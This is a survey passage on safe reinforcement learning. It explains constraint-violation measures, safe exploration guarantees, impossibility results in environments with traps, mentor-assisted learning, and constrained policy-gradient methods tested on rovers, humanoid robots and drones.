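Many other algorithms allow violations while learning and prove that the total stays small. The result depends on how they add up the violations. The weak and the strong total over K episodes are

weak = Σ [ C(πₖ) − d ]

strong = Σ max( 0, C(πₖ) − d )

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. In the weak total, an episode that costs less than the limit cancels one that costs more. An agent that alternates between failure costs of 0.2 and 0, with a limit of 0.1, has a weak total of zero although it breaks the limit in every second episode. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that earlier guarantees for primal-dual algorithms all used the weak total.

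The primal-dual planner for the two-speed machine, which keeps switching between its two policies, behaves the same way. In its first 1,100 rounds it chooses "always fast" about 351 times, each with a failure cost 0.245 above the limit, and "always slow" 749 times, each 0.1 below it. The weak total is about 11 and stops growing, while the strong total is about 86 and grows by 7 in every further 100 rounds.

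The weak total is the right measure for a company that cares only about how many machines break overall, since a breakdown costs the same in any episode. The strong total matters if different people bear the risk in different episodes, or if the limit is a legal standard that every episode must meet.

Müller and colleagues prevent the switching by adding a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small term that pulls the penalty weight on violations (the Lagrange multiplier) towards zero. These terms discourage extreme policies and extreme weights, so both the policy and the weight settle near the solution instead of circling it. Müller and colleagues prove that the total violation, counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which means that violations become small in most episodes. This was the first such result for an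 efficient primal-dual algorithm. The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy, as long as one exists with some slack, but it can break the limit early while it is still learning.

Costs can also cancel within an episode, with a cautious step making up for a dangerous one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by setting a limit for every step. It still allows violations during learning but limits their total size.

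### Continuous systems and recent guarantees

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so an agent cannot count visits to each state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) returns to Gaussian processes, but uses them to model the unknown dynamics instead of a safety function. It requires the agent to be safe in every episode, including while its performance is still improving. The analysis assumes that the designer knows how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and how far the dynamics can depart from the smoothness implied by the kernel.

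Planning for the worst dynamics that fit the data is usually too hard to do exactly. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw M random models of the dynamics and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the true dynamics, in which case a policy that is safe in all the models is also safe in reality. The method also requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of new information. When no safe policy can do so, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring.

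The proof needs a very large number of models. For a system with n state variables, it requires

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −n(B²/2 + φ) ) )

where B bounds the error of the initial model and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With n = 10, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, that is at least 1.45 billion models, even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and find that far fewer are enough in practice.

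In simulation, their method stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two standard balancing tasks, over five training runs each. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle made of tyres, steering it 60 times a second. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in all three training runs, while the version that relied on an average estimate had higher costs. The limit applied to the energy lost in collisions, so it could allow some collisions. The theorem does not cover the car experiment, which used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes.

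*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits the size of an agent's updates so that each uses at most half of the safety margin the agent is confident it has. Every policy the agent tries then keeps a minimum margin, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ can be at most 0.00005.

### When the starting assumptions are wrong

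The smoothness assumption is hard to check from inside the safe region. If the safety function can change by 0.2 per metre instead of the assumed 0.1, a square 3 metres from one that is 0.3 above the threshold could be 0.3 below it. Measurements can show that the assumed L is too small but not that it is large enough, because the steepest change may be at a crater rim the rover has not reached. For the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model's smoothness settings to get both safety and useful exploration, but a designer facing unknown terrain has no map to tune them on.

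In SafeMDP, the starting region can be a single safe state if some action there leads back to it. But the agent may then never find a better region if it would have to pass through unsafe states to reach it. Vignola and colleagues make this limit explicit by comparing their final policy only with policies the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

A mistake about the starting policy does more damage, because the agent relies on that policy from the first episode. If the policy's real cost is above the limit, DOPE breaks the limit throughout the first phase. Someone has to verify the policy before learning starts, because the agent can't safely run the thousands of trials needed to confirm a small failure probability.

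The episodic methods also assume that every episode can start afresh. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this requires manual resets, which are difficult in practice. A reset is impossible if a failure destroys the only machine. Small risks also add up over episodes as they do over steps, so under a limit on the total risk, exploration can add almost no risk in any one episode.

SafeMDP and Analogous Safe-state Exploration need no resets, because the agent only goes where it has established a way back. But SafeMDP requires each action to have a known, fixed result, and Analogous Safe-state Exploration requires a return that is certain to succeed. Neither method lets the agent accept a small, known risk of failure.

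## Why safe learning needs outside help, and what a mentor can guarantee

Every method described so far starts from something the designer already knows, such as a safe region, a working policy or a belief about the terrain. Without such knowledge, no learner can guarantee good results in an environment that may contain traps. Two small environments are enough to prove this.

### Two worlds that look the same

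Suppose a rover lands between two tunnels that look identical. One leads to a plain where it earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a pit where it earns nothing forever. In world A the left tunnel leads to the plain, and in world B the right one does. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an equivalent example, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

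If the rover takes the left tunnel with probability p, it ends up in the pit with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. In that world, the expected regret over T steps is at least T/2. This regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the length of the run. A successful learner has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

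Waiting doesn't help. Suppose the rover can also stay outside for a reward of ½ per step, and that it enters a tunnel at step t. By then it has lost (t − 1)/2. Nothing it has seen depends on which world it is in, so its choice is right in one world and wrong in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, it loses another (T − t + 1)/2. The total is T/2 for every t, and also if the rover never enters.

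The argument fails if the rover can detect a difference beforehand, such as daylight at the end of one tunnel, but using that difference also requires prior knowledge of what daylight means.

*Learning When Not to Learn* proves that a safe way to do nothing is not enough either. In its model, the agent sees an input at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the agent knows that the policy works at one familiar input. Suppose there are T steps and every input is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing may then earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 the first time. Averaged over these two cases, the regret is at least (LT − 1)/2 if the agent ever commits and T/2 if it never does, so it is linear in T either way.

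*Learning When Not to Learn* gives an algorithm that achieves sublinear regret without a mentor when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. The algorithm commits only within a limited distance of the familiar input, and stops committing where the evidence shows that doing so causes harm.

### How the usual scores hide a trap

Suppose the rover picks the wrong tunnel at the first step of a 1,000-step run. Its regret depends on how the designer measures it:

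| Comparison | Regret |
|---|---|
| The best policy from the start of the run | 1,000 |
| The same, with a reset to the landing site every 10 steps | 10 |
| The best action in each state the rover itself reaches | 1 |

With resets, the rover loses one episode and takes the other tunnel from then on. In the last row, the rover loses 1 for the wrong turn and nothing afterwards, because every action in the pit is equally bad. Assuming that the agent can recover from every error also hides the problem, because the theorem then covers neither world.

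Some episodic theories combine the first two ideas. They don't reset the agent's state between episodes, but they measure regret taking its earlier errors as given. Kosoy points out that an algorithm can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret by this measure. Algorithms designed to achieve such regret in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A related standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually do as well as is still possible from its current position. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that, for suitable discounting, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret over the whole run if the environment allows recovery. If it doesn't, even the policy that maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, because it may take a small gain now that leads to a trap later.

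### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous aim, even though it doesn't count past mistakes against the agent. Their environments need not be MDPs, so what happens next can depend on the whole history. The only restriction is that a computer program can calculate the probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled so that a value of 1 means receiving the largest reward forever.

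An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from the same history shrinks to zero with probability 1. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation where a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some constant positive probability.

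If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent therefore either is destroyed or eventually has no such opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent that can act in the real world can normally destroy itself.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent tries every plan infinitely often. Suppose such an agent, a rover, keeps returning to a cliff but only ever drives over a ledge there twice, surviving both times. Now imagine a second environment that is identical until the third attempt, after which every reward is 1. The rover never makes a third attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the second environment, it passes up a value of 1 every time it returns to the cliff, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

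The chance that an attempt destroys the rover never falls below some fixed positive level, so infinitely many attempts are certain to destroy it.

This proof needs the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches 1. An agent that already receives nearly the largest possible reward forever has almost nothing to gain from another attempt, so it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

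The theorem gives no deadline, so the destruction could come after any number of years. Inaccessibility can also be harmless, for example if someone fences off the cliff. The proof also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, including the one where a third fall leads to paradise. The theorem doesn't apply if a designer can rule out such environments in advance, but doing so again requires prior knowledge.

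An agent that only has to be optimal on average over time faces nearly the same result, restricted to opportunities that recur at a positive long-run rate. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may also escape the result, because it can stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always earns ½. The other earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability ½ to it earning 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, the probability that it will ever earn 1 falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action would have earned 1 from step 1,000 onward, the agent misses that reward forever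 because it has stopped trying the action.

### Delegating to an advisor

In the two-tunnel problem, the rover needs to ask a trustworthy mentor only once. The mentor takes the left tunnel, and the rover then knows which world it is in. In larger problems the agent has to decide when to ask, so a useful guarantee must limit both the regret and the number of questions.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can act for itself or let an advisor choose the action, and it sees what the advisor chose. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies both the transition probabilities of an MDP and the advisor's policy. The advisor must be "sane", which means that in every state it

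- never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable, and
- takes an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

The first condition requires the advisor's actions to satisfy the equation for g(s) in multichain MDPs. The second condition is weak. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that Kosoy's earlier analysis of a related problem needed a stronger condition, that the advisor's most likely choice was the optimal one. Where no action is dangerous, even an advisor that acts at random can be sane. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would keep losing reward, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

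The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. After each step, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

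If the agent never discarded hypotheses, it would have to delegate whenever any hypothesis, however unlikely, implied danger. But it may discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then nothing prevents it from entering a trap. The guarantee therefore allows some risk, which shrinks as the designer plans for longer horizons and lowers η.

The number of delegations stays small because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice reduces uncertainty, on average, by an amount at least proportional to ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the agent can delegate only about ln N/(ηε) times.

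With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, these are 1 million and 100, before constants. The constants are large, however. The regret bound also contains the factor

( N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1) )^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t measures how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable error costs. With N = 10, ε = 0.1, A = 4 and t = 10, this factor is about 137. The bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 350 million steps, even if the theorem's remaining constant is only 1.

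The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) describes an extension that covers tampering. Under certain assumptions, the agent never enters a state in which its reward signal or the advice it receives is corrupted.

### Mentee

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong requirement for a machine in the real world. Cohen and colleagues respond to their own negative result by proposing Mentee, an agent that considers every computable environment. Mentee chooses its own actions only to collect reward and leaves exploration to a mentor.

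At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by handing control to the mentor for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it eventually has little left to learn, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. Meanwhile, Mentee's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's, though the theorem doesn't give a rate for either result.

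The guarantee also compares the two values from whatever position Mentee has reached, so it still holds if Mentee falls into a pit while acting for itself, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. Plaut and colleagues therefore class Mentee among the methods whose guarantees disregard past errors.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. About a fifth of the squares were traps, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat,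 so the comparison with the other agents is more informative.

Later work adds a safety guarantee for the steps the agent takes on its own. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) matches its mentor and, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never causes an unprecedented event of limited complexity. The designer doesn't need to define which events are bad.

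*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result with a simpler method. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Over T steps, mentors act for about T^(2/3) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), though this comparison again starts the mentor from the agent's own position.

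If L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused that event. But L must double for each extra bit of program length, and the bound on performance grows with L². With L = 1 million, that bound guarantees nothing in the first 10³⁸ steps. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

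*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian beliefs, which are hard to compute in complex environments. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, but their product is its chance of surviving the whole run. The agent aims to bring this chance as close as possible to the mentor's while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

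A perfectly safe mentor is not enough to guarantee safe learning. Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, the run lasts 1 million steps, and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has one correct action out of two, chosen independently of the other sections. A wrong action adds a risk that averages 1 in 40,000 over a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the risk never changes abruptly.

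An agent that asks 1,000 questions gets information about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of surviving them is about e^(−11.25), or 0.001%, whereas the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that with suitably chosen sections the same happens to every agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

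They therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class with a limited capacity for such patterns. One measure of this capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few points, and a stricter measure covers arbitrary inputs.

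The second assumption is "local generalization". If the agent copies an action the mentor took in a state at distance r from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most Lr, for some constant L, from its chance if it took the mentor's action for the current state. Under these two assumptions, as the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk and the rate at which it asks questions both go to zero.

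### From prediction to reward in three steps

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an irreversible MDP with only occasional help. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 with a proof that turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps. One example is a run of T = 100 million steps, with states on a line of length 1 and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

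The first step starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and is normally told the right answer every time. Here the agent asks only at random moments, k times on average, so the bound on the number of wrong predictions grows by a factor of T/k. With k = 1 million, the agent makes about 100 mistakes.

The second step limits the damage from each mistake. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a state within distance ε where the mentor, when asked, took the same action. If there is none, it asks the mentor. When the agent still makes a mistake, it is copying an action the mentor took at most ε away, so the mistake adds a risk of at most Lε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 mistakes add a total risk of at most 0.01. Covering the line at this spacing takes about 10,000 more questions.

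The third step turns the safety bound into a bound on lost reward, using the same algorithm. A wrong action can earn less now, and it can lead to worse states than the mentor would have reached. The agent never observes its survival probabilities, so the second step's bound holds for any survival probabilities that satisfy local generalization. The proof can therefore define them from the MDP's real transition probabilities, so that a "catastrophe" means reaching a worse state than the mentor would have. The regret is then at most T + 1 times the second step's bound. Here that limit is about 1 million, or 1% of the largest possible reward.

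This regret compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state. If the agent enters the pit while the mentor reaches the plain, the agent's reward is compared with what the mentor earns on the plain, even if the agent does as well as possible in the pit.

For states with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore falls very slowly when n is large:

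| Dimensions | Growth of regret and questions | Run length at which the agent asks on 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |

Covering an n-dimensional space at spacing ε takes about 1/εⁿ questions to the mentor. A helicopter's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate require 12 numbers, so n is at least 12. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected beforehand could replace many of the questions.

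### What each result asks of the mentor

| Result | What the mentor must do | What the agent needs | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never give up long-run value, and sometimes act optimally | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Nearly optimal reward |
| Mentee | Follow a policy the agent considers possible | Beliefs over all computable environments | At least the mentor's value from its own position |
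| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed policy from a known class | Exact distances between states | Nearly the mentor's total reward |

No mentor has to recognise every danger. A pilot may never perform some fatal combination of control movements, even if he doesn't know it is fatal, and the agent can learn from what the pilot does. An overseer who only blocks dangerous actions would have to spot the combination in time.

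A mentor must also cope with situations the agent has created. Even an excellent pilot may be unable to save a helicopter that is already falling. Kosoy's definition addresses this problem by requiring the advisor to be sane in every state, even those the advisor would never have entered. Ebtekar and Cohen say the problem still needs study.

All these models also assume that the mentor answers within the same step. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover would have to wait over half an hour for an answer from Earth. This delay is manageable for a rover, which can stop and wait, but not for a helicopter in flight.

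### When the mentor makes a mistake

In Kosoy's method, even a very rare lapse by the advisor can do great damage. The agent checks only whether the advisor's chance of taking an action is exactly zero. If the advisor drives into a pit once in a billion times, the true hypothesis gives that action a chance above zero, so the action passes the check. An agent that then acts on a wrong hypothesis can drive into the pit far more often than its advisor would.

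Plaut and colleagues' agent approaches the mentor's level of safety, even if that level is low. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of failure per step has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent's chance gets close to that. Over 100,000 steps the mentor's chance falls to 0.005%, so an agent that fails immediately has almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

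Ebtekar and Cohen's agent tolerates some mistakes. If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed for a particular event, the agent cannot cause that event itself until mentors have caused it 36 times. This is useful only for accidents that the machine survives.

An agent might instead learn to correct its mentor. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a method for learning when an expert's answers are wrong, with regret that grows roughly as √T over T rounds. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the agent can lose in any round. If a wrong answer can destroy the machine, the agent may not survive long enough to learn that the answer was wrong.

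### When an unfamiliar state looks familiar

A mentor can help only if the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. Overestimating a distance is safe, because the agent only asks more often than necessary. If the agent underestimates one, it may act without asking, and the limit of Lε on the loss from a mistake no longer holds.

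For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone makes two patients with very different risks look nearly identical. Similarly, a rover whose camera cannot distinguish sand from rock would copy on sand what its mentor did on rock.

Kosoy's agent observes its state exactly, but it can be wrong about what the state implies. If its hypotheses don't include the true environment, it may become confident in a false one and stop delegating once the remaining hypotheses agree that an action is safe. Mentee's beliefs cover every computable environment, but it can still generalise wrongly from what it has seen and destroy itself while collecting reward.

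Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids much of this danger by treating anything sufficiently new as a threat. But it cannot tell good surprises from bad ones, so it also avoids some harmless actions. If an outcome is simple to describe but no mentor can achieve it, the agent will not achieve it either.

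## Training neural-network policies under safety constraints

Linear programs and safe sets require a list of states, which is impractical for most robots. In the test tasks used by Wagner and colleagues, a simulated robot's situation is described by up to 88 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁸⁸ states. Designers therefore use a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, to turn the current readings into action probabilities.

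Training changes the parameters θ a little at a time. Because the policy uses the same parameters in every state, an update that improves the robot's behaviour in one place can also change it in places the robot has not visited recently. An update may therefore make a safe policy unsafe.

### Lagrangian policy-gradient training

The simplest method applies the primal-dual approach to a network. Each round has four steps:

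1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Use the records to train two more networks, called critics. One predicts the future reward after an action, and the other predicts the future cost.
3. Adjust the policy to make actions more likely if their predicted reward, minus λ times their predicted cost, is better than the policy's average in that state.
4. Update the multiplier λ as before, using the average cost of the batch.

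Designers can add these steps to most standard learning algorithms, such as PPO, TRPO, SAC and TD3. They need to supply only a cost signal and a limit, not a model of the environment or a safe starting policy. However, the agent learns what is dangerous by incurring the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. So the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

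The cost also tends to swing above and below the limit, as it did for the two-speed machine. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that the critics can make this worse, because critics trained mostly on policies that break the limit may be unreliable for policies that meet it.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat λ as the output of a controller meant to hold the cost at the limit. The standard update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too high, and the cost keeps falling well below the limit before λ comes down.

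They add two terms. Writing e for the current cost minus the limit, the multiplier becomes

λ = max( 0, K_P e + K_I Σ e + K_D (e − previous e) )

In proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the proportional term, with weight K_P, reacts to a violation at once and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term, with weight K_D, reacts when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

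The equations resemble those for a weight on a spring, with the proportional term acting as friction. Suppose the cost changes each round in proportion to the gap between the multiplier λ and its ideal value. With integral control alone and small steps, the cost and λ keep oscillating. Adding a proportional term that removes 10% of the violation per round halves the size of the oscillations about every 13 rounds. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may cause instability.

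In one simulated task with a cost limit of 200, PID control greatly reduced violations, and it achieved the best results at the time on the Safety Gym benchmark. Later comparisons are less favourable. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian update, even after considerable tuning.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, not only the last one. Their method, CPO, predicts the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it. The prediction relies on data from the old policy:

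C(new) ≈ C(old) + average of A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. It is averaged over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there.

The prediction is wrong to the extent that the new policy visits different states. Suppose a rover visits a ledge in 10% of runs and drives off it on 10% of visits, so it fails in 1% of runs. An update raises both the chance of visiting the ledge and the chance of driving off on each visit to 20%. Each change alone would raise the failure probability by one percentage point, so the formula, without discounting, predicts 3%. The true probability is 4%, because the rover also takes the greater risk on the additional visits.

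CPO limits this error by keeping the new policy close to the old one. It measures the difference with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each update maximises the predicted reward, subject to a predicted cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most δ. The policies that satisfy the second condition form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost then satisfies

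C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest.

With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 0.13. With γ = 0.99, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 14, which guarantees nothing if the cost is a failure probability. Reducing this to 0.01 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the policy would hardly change with each update. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably never breaks the limit if the first policy meets it, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice.

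### Approximations that weaken the guarantee

The proof assumes that CPO solves each update exactly. In practice, the algorithm uses linear approximations of the predicted reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, as *TRC* (2023) describes. It also estimates the advantages from a limited number of runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis to a different risk constraint, notes that neither its bounds nor CPO's account for this estimation error.

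These errors can put the policy over the limit, possibly so far that no policy in the trust region meets it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as possible. After either kind of step, a line search shortens the update until the estimated cost and divergence are acceptable. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a related method that uses both safeguards because even a recovery step can break the constraint. The line search relies on the same imperfect estimates, so it catches errors in the straight-line approximation but not errors in the data.

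### Robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues use a different update, whose guarantee allows for errors in the estimates. Write F(θ) for the amount by which the failure probability exceeds the limit, so that F is negative for a safe policy. The algorithm starts with the direction that raises the reward fastest. It then finds the closest direction ξ that satisfies

αF(θ) + ∇F(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

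and moves the parameters by hξ, where h is the step size. The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which each parameter changes the failure probability. The designer chooses the positive constants α and β.

To see why this keeps the policy safe, suppose that ∇F changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters. Then

F(new) ≤ F + h ∇F·ξ + (Lh²/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ (1 − αh)F − (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖²

The first inequality holds for any smooth function, and the second follows from the condition on ξ. If h is below β/L, the last term can only lower the bound, so F(new) is at most (1 − αh)F. With αh = 0.1, if a policy's failure probability is 5 percentage points below the limit, one update can raise it by at most half a point. If the failure probability starts 5 points above the limit, it is less than half a point above it after 22 updates.

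A real learner has only estimates of F and ∇F. Let b be the bias in the estimate of F, b′ the bias in each component of the gradient, n the number of parameters and e the permitted sampling error. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no policy during training exceeds the limit by more than

b + e + (√n b′ + e)² / ( 2α(β − Lh) )

where h is now the largest step size. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks until it reaches this level. A designer can compensate by aiming for a limit that is lower by the same amount. The proof assumes that some direction satisfies the estimated condition at every update.

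The bound is much weaker for large networks. With n = 100,000, b = 0, b′ = 0.001, e = 0.01, and both α and β − Lh equal to 1, the failure probability may exceed the limit by about 6 percentage points, mostly because of the tiny bias in each component of the gradient. If each component of a run's gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, each update requires about 46 billion runs for 95% confidence over 1,000 updates.

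They also prove that the algorithm keeps returning to policies that nearly satisfy the standard conditions for a local constrained optimum.

### The humanoid and drone tests

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on real robots without further training. For a Unitree G1 humanoid, they trained separate policies for three tasks:

| Task | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
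| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure between the feet |
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high |

One study measured the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation. In walking, the study's method had far fewer such episodes than PPO without a constraint, and eventually earned a similar reward. It also kept to the height limits in squatting and crawling, while PPO did not. In squatting, it was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher reward than CPO and about the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well when the penalty was right, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

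The second robot was a small Crazyflie drone that had to reach a new target every 5 seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards it. In simulation, the violation rate stayed low throughout training. PPO with safety penalties earned a similar task reward but violated the requirements more often, and larger penalties made its training unstable. On the real drone, the trained policy avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

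The theory does not cover these experiments because, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge, they used fewer runs and different step sizes than the proofs require. They also have no tight bounds on the biases in their estimates, and the crawling limit changed from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training. The robots were considerably safer than the guarantees alone would imply.

The experiments also used a different constraint, with a cost at every step, because a signal that records only whether an episode contained a violation tended to stall learning. For an episode of 500 steps and a failure limit d, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 − d/500 and a safe one has a cost of −d/500, or slightly higher near the boundary. If the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most d, and so is the failure probability.

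However, they discounted these costs because it worked better, and discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.999, a 1% limit over 500 steps guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 1.3%. With γ = 0.99, it guarantees only that the probability is at most 30%. Their paper gives a correction that restores the original limit but makes the policy more cautious.

### Safety critics and their conservative versions

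All the methods so far change the policy between batches of runs. To prevent a failure during a run, the agent has to judge an action before taking it. A safety critic is a network that estimates the probability of eventual failure after action a in state s. It learns from the relation

Q(s, a) = E[ 1 if s′ is a failure state, otherwise Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The agent can reject any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold, such as 5%. If the threshold applies afresh at every step, the total risk can still build up over a run.

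The critic needs examples of failure. If the recorded runs contain none, a critic that estimates zero risk for every action will fit all of them. The examples can come from a simulator, past accidents, or deliberate crashes of a cheap copy of the machine.

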